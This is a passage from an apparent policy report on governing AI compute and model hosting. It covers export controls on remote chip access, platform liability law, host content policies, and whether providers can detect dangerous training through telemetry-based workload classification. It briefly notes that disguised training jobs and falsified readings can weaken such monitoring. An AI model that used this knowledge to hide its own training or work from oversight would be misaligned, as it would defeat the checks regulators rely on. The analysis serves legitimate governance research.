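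BIS's position is strongest when somebody ships new chips to a foreign data centre, because the chips are American-controlled goods and BIS has long restricted goods according to their use. Its position is weaker when an operator already owns the chips and signs a contract with a new tenant. BIS then has to call the contract a transfer of the hardware, although nothing leaves the building and the tenant receives only the results of calculations. BIS's support for the bill doesn't settle whether it already has this power, because an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has.

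The claim about the older control is more doubtful. Companies that relied on BIS's published advice could learn that some of their arrangements had been illegal for three years. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licences for current tenants would lift.

Operators have a practical reason to comply even if they doubt the law. BIS can make it harder for them to buy chips, and few data centres could compete for long without new ones. A lawsuit would also be difficult, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from much of the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face. A challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

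No challenge or amendment to the rule appears to have become public by early December 2026. On 3 December, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the rule in its original form. The rule's origin may matter if BIS reconsiders it, because the announcement says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

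### Other governments

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that develop them. A developer who uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model must notify the European Commission, but the company that rented out the chips does not have to identify the developer or report the training run. In the EU and the UK, the main rules for cloud companies concern the security of their own services.

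China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires internet companies, among others, to check their customers' identities and refuse service to anyone who won't identify themselves. This requirement is broader than the American rules because it covers domestic customers, but it doesn't address whether a model is dangerous.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures could help the government notice missing chips, since a data centre running 10,000 chips should use far more electricity than one running 1,000. They wouldn't show who rents the chips or why.

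### Headquarters instead of purpose

BIS justifies its rule by citing the harm that advanced AI could cause, including through better weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. But whether a company needs a licence depends mainly on where it is headquartered. A Lebanese retailer that wants 1,000 H100s in Osaka to train a customer-service chatbot falls under the rule. An Indian company that wants 10,000 of the same chips to train a model for finding security flaws doesn't, unless it is working for a restricted company or has a parent in a restricted country.

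The location of a customer's headquarters is only a rough guide to the customer's purpose, but a data centre operator can check it by comparing the customer's statements with company registers and ownership records. The customer's plans are much harder to verify, as Heim and Egan pointed out. Checking headquarters suits the aim of slowing China's AI industry but does little about dangerous projects elsewhere.

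The American measures differ in how much they would have a provider find out:

| Measure | Customers covered | Identity | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Foreign customers of American providers | Yes | Only for reports on large training runs | Not final |
| SB 1047 | Anyone renting enough to train a covered model, including Americans | Yes | Yes | Vetoed |
| January 2026 H200 rule | Remote users of the exported chips | Yes | No general check | In force |
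| November 2026 rule | Customers of foreign data centres with covered chips | Yes, including owners | Mainly for the recommender exception and work for restricted companies | In force |

The November rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. Chips installed there have not been exported, so section 744.24 doesn't apply to them, according to National Law Review. Under this section, a Chinese company could need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not in Virginia. A remote user gets the same computing from either place, though BIS may worry less about chips that American authorities can inspect. The January 2024 proposal would have made the Virginia provider identify this customer, and the Remote Access Security Act might let BIS control the rental.

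Other American laws still apply in Virginia. A provider may not serve people or companies on the Treasury's sanctions lists, so it has reason to screen customers' names. A separate export-control rule bars Americans from knowingly supporting foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction, or certain countries' military-intelligence services, without a licence. In May 2025 BIS warned that such support could include providing computing to train AI models. This rule concerns the customer's purpose, but it depends on what the provider knows and doesn't routinely require providers to ask every customer about its plans.

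For an ordinary American customer, the law requires even less. If a start-up in Texas rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia, none of the federal rules described here require the provider to establish who owns the start-up or what it is training. The provider will probably ask some of these questions anyway, for commercial reasons. Of the American measures in the table, only SB 1047 would have required the provider to ask about a domestic customer's purpose, and only when the customer rented enough computing to train one of the largest models.

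## What the law and hosts' own rules now require of code hosts

By default, neither American nor European law holds a website responsible for what its users upload. In the US, the website mostly keeps this protection even if it knows about the material, while in the EU a host loses it if it learns of something illegal and fails to act. Legislators wrote both rules with posts, pictures and videos in mind, and courts have had little chance to apply either to an AI model.

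### Section 230 and uploaded models

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation, the victim can sue the user but usually not the site, even if the site ignored a complaint. Another clause protects a site that removes objectionable material in good faith.

Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, so a host that knowingly stores child sexual abuse material can still be prosecuted. Federal law requires hosts to report such material when they find it, but not to search for it. Section 230 also doesn't cover intellectual property claims. Copyright law has its own safe harbour, which frees a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, mainly removing material after a valid complaint. Hugging Face lets the uploader contest a complaint,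 after which the complainant has 14 business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy of the company's rules with commentary.

Section 230 applies fairly well to a model file uploaded by a stranger, because the uploader chose the parameters and the host only stores them. Someone harassed by the GPT-4chan bot would therefore probably have lost a suit against Hugging Face for hosting the model. Plaintiffs can sometimes get around Section 230 by suing over a company's own product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling, because the claim concerned Snap's design rather than a user's message. A similar claim against a model host would be more plausible if it concerned a tool the host had built for running models.

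Hugging Face runs models as well as hosting them. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) list several services for doing so, and Gorwa and Veale note that it charges by the hour for the hardware behind some Spaces, the small apps on its site. Suppose a visitor uploads a photograph of a colleague to a Space and asks it to remove her clothes. The Space's author supplies the code, another developer may have supplied the model, and Hugging Face supplies the machine that produces the image.

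Section 230 doesn't protect Hugging Face if it is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing that image. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the same appeals court held that a site loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful, but not if it only provides a neutral tool. Hugging Face could argue that it rents the same machines to every Space and doesn't choose what they produce. The victim could reply that the image didn't exist until Hugging Face's machines made it. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it wasn't meant to protect companies from the consequences of what their AI tools generate, but a court doesn't have to follow their view.

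The facts of each case would matter. In her July 2026 letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face how it, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service provider each help prevent misuse. Even without Section 230, the victim would need a legal claim against the host, such as aiding and abetting.

### Notices under the Digital Services Act

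The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) frees a host from liability for material it stores for a user, as long as the host doesn't know the material is illegal. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. The act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users upload.

Anyone can send a host a notice explaining why something is illegal and giving its exact location. The host is then treated as knowing about the illegal content if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal research. A notice about a Space that advertises undressed pictures of a named actress would probably meet this test. A notice that a general language model might help a hacker probably wouldn't, because the sender hasn't identified anything illegal.

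The host must tell an uploader why it removed their content. Larger platforms must also offer a way to complain, so Hugging Face's policy lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. The heaviest duties, which include assessing and reducing risks across the whole service, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub claimed 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably much smaller. They point out that user numbers are a poor measure of a model host's influence, because one developer who downloads a model can build an app that affects many people.

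As with Section 230, the host's position is weaker when it runs the model. European courts have denied the exemption to companies whose active role gives them knowledge of the material or control over it. Hugging Face controls the machines but may know nothing about a particular image, and a visitor may be the only person who ever sees it. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred AI Forensics' findings to the European Commission, the French regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content.

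### When a model counts as illegal content

A host can also face a complaint that the model file itself is illegal. The clearest case is a model that reproduces memorised illegal material. Gorwa and Veale liken such a model to a compressed copy of the material. If the law treated the model differently from a compressed copy, people could exchange illegal images freely by hiding them in models.

It's harder to classify a model that can produce a new illegal image but contains no copy of one. A court might treat the model as equivalent to the image if the uploader included a prompt that produces the image, or it might decide that the model's ability to produce one is enough. The second approach would threaten many general image generators, because their developers can rarely prove that no prompt will produce an illegal picture.

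UK law already comes close to the second approach in some areas. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs" of children, including data that someone can convert into one, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that a generative model could sometimes qualify. They also think a language model that could rephrase a terrorist training manual would probably fall under the Terrorism Act 2000, which covers information useful to someone preparing an attack. On these readings, the laws would cover models that nobody designed for abuse, but the readings are the opinion of two scholars, and prosecutors may prefer easier cases.

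Data protection law might also apply when a model combines scattered facts about a private person. European law protects sensitive personal information even when it is inaccurate, so a person might object to a model that invents their political opinions.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the companies that develop or use AI. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Open-weight developers can skip most of the documentation if their licence is genuinely open and they don't charge for the model. If the model passes the act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, they lose this exemption and must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

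Someone who modifies a model can become a developer under the act, but few hobbyists will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a modifier becomes a developer when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁴ FLOP. A fine-tuning job of 10²⁰ FLOP is 10,000 times smaller, so a person can remove a model's safeguards without taking on a developer's duties.

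The act has no category for model hosts. Gorwa and Veale, who studied a draft, thought a host might qualify as a "distributor", like a shop selling somebody else's product. But a distributor's checks would be hard to reconcile with the rule that hosts needn't examine every upload, and the final act leaves the DSA's liability exemptions intact. Gorwa and Veale also note that EU product regulators can order takedowns and require online intermediaries to cooperate. A host may therefore have to remove a model it had no duty to check beforehand.

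The EU amended the act in July 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

The ban applies to the people who supply or use these systems. It clearly covers a Space made to undress people, but its application to a general image editor is less clear. The European Parliament's negotiating position would have exempted systems with effective safeguards. The ban may also not cover a file of model parameters on its own, because the act treats a model as only one part of an AI system, which normally has an interface as well. In that case, the thousands of add-on files used to imitate celebrities could remain outside the ban until someone puts them into an app.

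The ban can still affect hosts through the DSA. Once an undressing app is illegal, a precise complaint about it gives the host knowledge of illegal content. A host that ignores the complaint risks losing its exemption from liability.

### Laws on sexual images and the tools that make them

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a realistic AI-generated one. Since 19 May 2026, websites built around users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

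A model file isn't an image, so the act doesn't require Hugging Face to remove a model that makes these pictures. It could require Hugging Face to remove sample pictures from the model's page, where developers can display examples, according to Hassan's letter. An image that a Space returns privately to one visitor may not count as published until the visitor shares it.

Some states go further. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes. California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, lets victims sue people who knowingly help others make such images. A company can be presumed liable if it is still supplying an online service whose primary purpose is making them 30 days after it receives evidence of what the service does. This is close to a gatekeeper duty and could reach compute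 providers as well as hosts. However, companies may argue that Section 230 overrides the state laws.

The UK targets tools more directly. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images. A model can fall under the offence before anyone has used it, but the offence doesn't cover every image generator that could produce such images, because it depends on what the tool was made or adapted for. In England and Wales, it is now also an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent or to ask someone else to create one. Ministers announced in December 2025 that they would also ban "nudification" tools.

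Australia's online safety standard for websites and apps, in force since December 2024, explicitly covers platforms that distribute AI models and requires them to set and enforce terms against the worst material. Hugging Face seems to reflect this in its policy, where it tells users to take "appropriate steps" before uploading a model to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or "pro-terror" material. ConductAtlas labels the clause as one for Australian users. The clause leaves the checking to the uploader, who may be the person trying to cause the harm.

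| Law | Images | Tools | Main consequence for a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Yes | No | Remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request |
| California AB 621 | Yes | Yes, services mainly for making sexual deepfakes | Possible liability for continuing to supply one after notice |
| EU AI Act ban | No | Yes, AI systems | No separate duty, but a DSA notice may require removal |
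| UK law | Yes | Yes, for child sexual abuse images | Risk of an offence if it knowingly supplies the tool |
| Australian standard | Yes | Yes | Set and enforce terms for uploaded models |

### What the hosts' own rules forbid

GitHub bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges a project by its context, including its settings and documentation, how its author promotes it, the sites it links to and the help its author gives users. For example, GitHub could allow a face-swapping program if its page described film editing, but remove the same code if the page linked to a forum for sexual deepfakes.

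GitHub modelled this rule on its malware policy, as it explained in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024). Under that policy, GitHub assumes good intent when people publish code that has both good and bad uses. It restricts such code only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack that is using its site. It usually does this by requiring users to log in, and removes code only as a last resort. It keeps restrictions temporary where possible and lets the author appeal. GitHub is less tolerant on its npm registry, because people use npm to install and run code rather than study it.

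These rules are poorly suited to software that removes a model's safeguards. Such software can help someone generate all three kinds of banned material, but its author can truthfully describe it as a general tool. GitHub's malware policy concerns attacks that cause technical harm, such as data loss or downtime, and doesn't mention help with biological weapons.

Hugging Face's rules are broader. Its first terms, in 2021, did little more than require content to be lawful and allow the company to remove it. The policy it adopted after GPT-4chan had clear rules for comments and discussions but only invited feedback on models. In June 2023 the company dropped this distinction, and staff began to consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Gorwa and Veale reproduce the list of banned material from August 2023, which included content that harms others, content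 published without the consent of the people it represents, and content promoting weapons development. A model that imitates an actress could violate the rule on consent even if its page contained nothing sexual.

The policy in use in October 2026 was still dated April 2025, so Hugging Face had apparently not rewritten it after AI Forensics' findings in July. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* also quotes bans on malicious code and on content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers. Hugging Face has no exception for security research as explicit as GitHub's, so its staff have more freedom to remove a hacking model and the developer has less certainty.

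Hugging Face also scans models for malicious code through the security firm Protect AI and shows users the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scans protect users from attacks hidden in the files but don't show whether a model will make abusive images.

Hugging Face's terms hold users solely responsible for what they upload and let the company remove anything it has concerns about. They also cap its liability at $50 for free services. A victim who never used the site hasn't agreed to that cap, so it mainly protects Hugging Face from its own users. Removal has limited effect because, under the terms, anyone who makes a model public without a licence of its own grants every other user an irrevocable licence to copy and distribute it.

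Some of those licences restrict use. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, end a user's rights if, for instance, the user tries to predict who will commit crimes or makes realistic images of people without disclosing that they are artificial. Courts are more likely to enforce a licence that users had to accept before downloading, but somebody still has to discover the violation and sue.

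Civitai's rules have changed the most. In late 2023 they covered only how people used models and what the models produced. In 2025 Civitai also banned the models themselves if they depicted real people. It announced that uploaders would have "a short period of time" before their models disappeared, and 404 Media found that users had organised on Discord to save copies. The notice was fair to people with harmless models, but it also gave abusers time to move theirs. In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from the UK, citing the burden of the country's Online Safety Act.

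Published rules don't show how often a host enforces them. The DSA requires all but the smallest hosts to publish yearly reports on their moderation, but a report's total for removals may count models for sexual deepfakes together with spam. Hassan therefore asked Hugging Face how many Spaces and other tools it had identified as able to make non-consensual intimate images, and how many it had removed.

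Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face may bring more money for this work. In his announcement, Huang said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation. He made firmer promises about openness, including that Hugging Face would go on supporting open models "from every model builder". Hugging Face could still delete abusive models under that promise, but refusing to host a whole country's models would be hard to reconcile with it. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hopes to increase its users more than fivefold, to 100 million. That growth could bring it closer to the DSA's threshold for the heaviest duties, depending on how many of the new users are in the EU.

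### Chinese models on American sites

US officials have discussed making hosts responsible for Chinese open-weight models, mostly because of security and competition with China. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, the options Axios reported in July 2026 included security warnings, putting Chinese AI laboratories on a sanctions list, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies hosting Chinese models.

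The Commerce Department had reportedly drafted rules on Chinese open models by the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. The idea regained support after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and there were some changes in White House staff. OpenAI strategist Dean Ball expected the government to create just enough legal risk around Chinese models to deter regulated businesses from using them. He warned that scaring the largest cloud providers away from these models would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers".

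A liability order would affect hosts the most. An executive order can't repeal Section 230, so the government would probably have to rely on its national security powers over foreign technology, as it did when it restricted Chinese software in cars. It would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. About 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to The National Law Review. If the order covered derivatives, Hugging Face might have to trace the origins of a large share of its uploads, including many by American developers.

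The sanctions list under discussion was the Entity List. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that listing a laboratory would effectively block Americans from accessing its technology without a licence. But the list mainly controls what companies supply to a listed organisation. An American who downloads a published model isn't supplying anything to its developer, so the government might need another rule to keep the files off American sites.

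In August, the White House exempted open models from its voluntary testing programme. The exemption covers American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites people familiar with the plan. Only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go to the government for testing before release. Officials could revisit the exemption if open models suddenly became much more capable. The programme applies to developers, so it would have placed no duty on hosts even without the exemption.

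In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service and would have to say so on its website. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two House committees are also investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. But the government had not restricted or punished the Chinese developers, and none of the measures discussed since July had become a legal requirement for hosts.

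The government can quickly restrict access to a closed model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an unpublished letter to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to two new models, and one of them stayed unavailable abroad for about three weeks. That worked because Anthropic ran the models itself. A similar letter to Hugging Face could stop new downloads of an open-weight model but wouldn't affect existing copies.

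### Models that no host has to refuse

Neither US federal law nor EU law requires a host to examine a model before publishing it. The laws on specific harms deal almost entirely with sexual images, where legislators can describe the illegal result precisely. Many other dangerous models remain lawful to host.

Someone who removes Llama's safeguards so that it answers questions about biological weapons probably uses too little computing power to count as a developer under the AI Act, and anyone complaining to the host would struggle to identify anything illegal in the file. A small specialised model that helps design toxins could also fall below the act's threshold for systemic risk. A model that finds and exploits software flaws is lawful in most circumstances, and GitHub's policy favours keeping such tools available to researchers. Even a file that imitates an actress may stay online in the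 US if its page shows no sexual images and nobody can prove what it is for.

If someone uploaded a model trained to give step-by-step help with making a pathogen, and described it as a biology tutor, neither Hugging Face nor GitHub would have a legal duty in the US or the EU to find out what it could do. Both companies can delete models like this under their own terms. A host could still face prosecution if it knowingly helped a terrorist group, and the UK's broad terrorism law might cover some language models.

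## Whether suppliers can detect dangerous work

A law could require model hosts to find out what a model uploaded as a "biology tutor" can really do, or compute providers to find out what their customers are training. Neither requirement would help much if suppliers couldn't meet it, or if they had to investigate thousands of harmless users for every dangerous one.

A compute provider knows fairly accurately how much computing a customer has used, because it bills for the chips and can convert chip-hours into a rough FLOP total. It can often infer from how the chips behaved what kind of job the customer ran, such as training a model or answering users' requests. But it can rarely tell from this information whether the result is dangerous. Suppose two companies each rent 500 chips for a month to train a protein-design model, one to improve enzymes for washing powder and the other to design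 toxins. If they use the same software and similar amounts of data, their bills would be identical and their chips would draw about the same power.

### How a provider classifies a job

Workload classification works because training a model and running one put different demands on a chip. In both cases the chip calculates the model's output, but in training it also works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the errors, then updates the parameters. Working backwards takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the output, so training on a passage of text uses roughly three times as much energy as just processing it.

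Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a system that uses these differences. Telemetry here means the measurements that a chip already reports about itself. The system works in four steps:

1. **Collect signals.** Once a second, software records nine readings from each chip, including its power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and the rate at which data moves in and out. It doesn't read the customer's code, data or parameters.
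2. **Calculate features.** The software divides the readings into short windows, 30 seconds long in the main tests, and reduces each window to 166 numbers. Some are simple averages and ranges. Others describe how the readings change, for example whether the power rises and falls in a regular cycle.
3. **Classify each window.** A random forest, which combines the results of 400 decision trees, estimates the probability that the chip is training a model. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, learned from labelled examples.
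4. **Raise an alert.** If the probability exceeds a chosen limit, staff can investigate. A provider that wants to avoid bothering customers would set the limit high. A regulator looking for secret training might set it low and accept more false alarms.

The changes over time matter because simpler measures don't reliably distinguish training from other jobs. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations on one type of chip, and 101 of them did about as much arithmetic per unit of data moved as training does.

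The test of the full system covered 1,404 runs, lasting about 117 chip-hours in total, on nine models of Nvidia chip ranging from a laptop processor to the B200. The chips trained a model in 867 of the runs and ran a finished one in 352. The rest involved other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The system classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

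That false-alarm rate applies to each 30-second window, not to whole jobs. A chatbot that runs for a day spans 2,880 windows, and the system would wrongly flag about 88 of them. A provider would therefore need another rule, such as raising an alert only when most of the windows in an hour look like training. This would remove many false alarms, but some could remain because a job that resembles training in one window may well resemble it in the next.

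The experiment was also tiny by commercial standards, since a cluster of 10,000 chips would get through its 117 chip-hours in 42 seconds. The largest machines tested had eight chips, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips across many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training runs to remain recognisable because the chips have to exchange so much data, and their system detected training on several chips more reliably than on one. They didn't test services with many simultaneous users, or chips from other makers, such as Google's TPUs.

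The system's performance is less certain when a customer deliberately disguises a job. In tests, it recognised most of the disguised training, but it did worse, sometimes much worse, against unfamiliar methods of disguise.

Even a perfect version of the system would detect only training, whether or not it was dangerous. In the tests, it correctly flagged runs that taught a small model to recognise objects in photographs. Most customers would freely admit to training a model, so an alert would be useful mainly when a customer had claimed to be doing something else or when the law required a report on large training runs.

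### Which methods are ready

In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods of monitoring and control on a scale from deployable now to speculative. It rated monitoring billing records and other account data as deployable now, along with workload classification when customers cooperate. Making classification reliable against uncooperative customers would take more engineering but no basic research. Ansari found that nobody had yet systematically tested classifiers against disguised jobs. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later.

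A data centre's electricity use can reveal heavy computing, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for identifying training from power use. The signal is also noisy. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) examined a research cluster of 448 chips at MIT and attributed only 31% of the variation in five-minute power changes to changes in the number of chips in use. The rest came from fluctuations within running jobs.

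Secure meters built into the chips could count operations directly, but Ansari classes them as still needing research and development. Ansari cites one estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough data centres. A law passed now would have to rely on billing records and workload classification for most of that time.

### What a host can learn from a file

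A model host can examine the model file, which a compute provider usually can't. Some model formats can run commands on a user's computer when the user opens the file. Scanners can detect malicious commands, but they miss some. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a report of bugs in one scanner, Picklescan, that let malicious models through.

Another approach is to load the model in a controlled setting and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes such a tool, whose developers found four real malware samples and reported them to Hugging Face. One would have given an attacker remote access to the victim's computer through a server rented from AWS. Hugging Face removed that model within two days, and AWS acted against the server. Both kinds of supplier can evidently respond quickly to a specific, proven threat. But this approach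 could miss a model that explains how to make a poison, because such a model may contain no malicious code.

A host can also look for **known copies**. It calculates a file's fingerprint, a short code derived from the contents, and compares it with those of banned files. This would catch an exact copy whatever the uploader named it. However, changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and people often publish altered models for good reasons. Unsloth, a community account, publishes compressed versions of other developers' models and is the third-largest source of derivative models on Hugging Face, according to Constellation Research. A host could instead compare parameters, since those of a lightly adapted model usually stay close to the original's. This would show that two models were related, but not whether the adaptation was harmful.

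The stated purpose is the easiest thing to check. Names, descriptions and tags were enough to identify the models in *Deepfakes on Demand*, but an uploader who expects such a check can misstate a model's purpose.

A model's file is mostly a very long list of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether the model could design a toxin. The host usually has to run the model on test tasks. A few requests may be enough to test an image editor, as in Bouchaud and Semenzin's undressing test, but a biology test needs a specialist to judge whether the answers would work in a laboratory. Even then, the model may answer poorly only because the tester used the wrong prompt. Tools and memory can also make a model more capable, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training*, so a model that seems harmless when tested alone may still be dangerous.

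### The burden on hosts

The number of models on Hugging Face nearly doubled in the year to spring 2026, according to Plushcap's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own report. If growth continued at that rate, about half of the 3 million models on the site in September were added in the past year, or roughly 4,000 a day. Constellation Research puts new derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone at 180 to 210 a day. When the site passed one million models, The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast with users creating new AI repositories* reported that a new model, dataset or app was uploaded every ten seconds, or about 8,600 a day.

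Suppose Hugging Face ran an automatic test on 4,000 new models a day, and each test took an hour on one chip. This would require about 170 chips running around the clock. At $5 per chip-hour, it would cost $20,000 a day, or a little over $7 million a year, which the company could probably afford. Finding enough experts would be harder. If 2% of the models needed a specialist's review, and each review took four hours, the company would need 40 specialists working eight hours every day.

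GitHub's volume is far greater, at about 94 million commits a day, so it could examine only a small fraction of them closely. Both companies would have to choose where to look, perhaps starting with apps that edit pictures of people or with projects that are suddenly attracting many users.

### Why false alarms matter more for small jobs

Suppose a provider had a detector that recognised 98% of dangerous jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. No such detector exists, and the numbers here are only an illustration. If the provider checked a million small jobs, of which 10 were dangerous, it would get:

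**true alerts: 10 × 0.98 ≈ 10**

**false alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000**

Only about one alert in a thousand would be right. If the provider used the same detector on 200 very large customers, two of them dangerous, it would get about two true alerts and two false ones. Half of its alerts would be right, although the detector was no better. What has changed is how common dangerous customers are among those the provider checks. In general:

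**share of alerts that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)**

Here *p* is the share of jobs that are dangerous, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *p* is very small, most alerts are false alarms unless *f* is also very small. For half of the alerts on the million small jobs to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.

The same arithmetic is more encouraging for deepfake models. 404 Media found 5,000 of them on Hugging Face in 2025, which would be about one in 600 even of the 3 million models there now.

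| What the supplier checks | Number checked | Dangerous | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small jobs | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Very large customers | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Hosted models, for deepfakes | 3,000,000 | 5,000 | 4,900 | 29,950 | 14% |

About one alert in seven would be right, and the share would rise if the host checked only models that generate images. A host can also settle many of these alerts by looking at a few generated pictures. By contrast, a large cloud running a million small jobs a week would need about 250 full-time staff to spend an hour on each alert, and they often couldn't settle an alert without asking to see the customer's work.

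A second detector with the same error rates would cut the 10,000 false alerts to about 100 and keep nearly all the true ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. But two detectors that read the same power data would probably make many of the same mistakes. A better second check might use evidence unrelated to the job, such as a false name or a stolen payment card.

A provider with 200 large customers hardly needs a detector because it can question all of them, as Egan and Heim's scheme would require for customers above a threshold. These customers may also account for most of the computing. On the MIT cluster, jobs lasting more than a day used 70% of the chip-hours, although a small research cluster in 2021 is only a rough guide to today's commercial clouds.

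However, the largest jobs aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. A provider that vets only its largest customers could miss these projects. If it tried to find them among its small jobs, it would mostly investigate innocent people.

### Checking without reading customers' work

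One reply to customers who want their projects kept confidential is that the provider can collect only metadata, meaning information about the job but not its contents. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings fit this description. Collecting them needn't slow the machines down either. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) used similar readings, taken every second from a large academic cluster, and reports a negligible effect on the machines.

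The researchers on that project let users opt out for privacy reasons. A legal duty could hardly allow this, because customers with something to hide would opt out. The project also recorded job names, which can reveal a lot about a customer's plans. More detailed physical measurements can expose the work itself. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers recovered a model's design and parameters from signals its hardware gave off. Some of this research used millions of readings a second, which contain far more information than one reading a second. A law that relied on metadata would therefore need to limit how finely providers measure and how long they keep the results.

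A third party could also do the sensitive work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited auditors could review a provider's bills and chip allocations to verify how much computing each customer received, and report twice a year. They rate this moderately effective and relatively invasive. The US does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors. An audit would keep some information from the government, but it would verify only the amount of computing, which is already the easiest thing to find out.

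Outside verification matters more when a company such as Google trains models on its own machines, because a company that controls the whole data centre could falsify the readings. A customer who rents a machine can't easily alter the provider's readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current chips offer few readings an outsider can trust in this situation, and proposes measuring how the chips respond to test calculations.

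Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around a chip's power cables. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They tested 17 language models and 25 other tasks, but on only one H200 chip. An auditor could own the sensor, but would need access to the building and probably a permanent presence there.

Confidential computing comes closest to showing whether a model is dangerous, because a developer could use it to prove the result of an agreed safety test without revealing the model. Ansari considers it promising but not ready. In April, the protected hardware areas it relies on didn't support jobs that used several AI chips at once, so they couldn't be used for large training runs. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into similar areas on ordinary processors. The method also requires the developer's cooperation and a test that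 can reveal whether the model is dangerous.

### A trial on real customers

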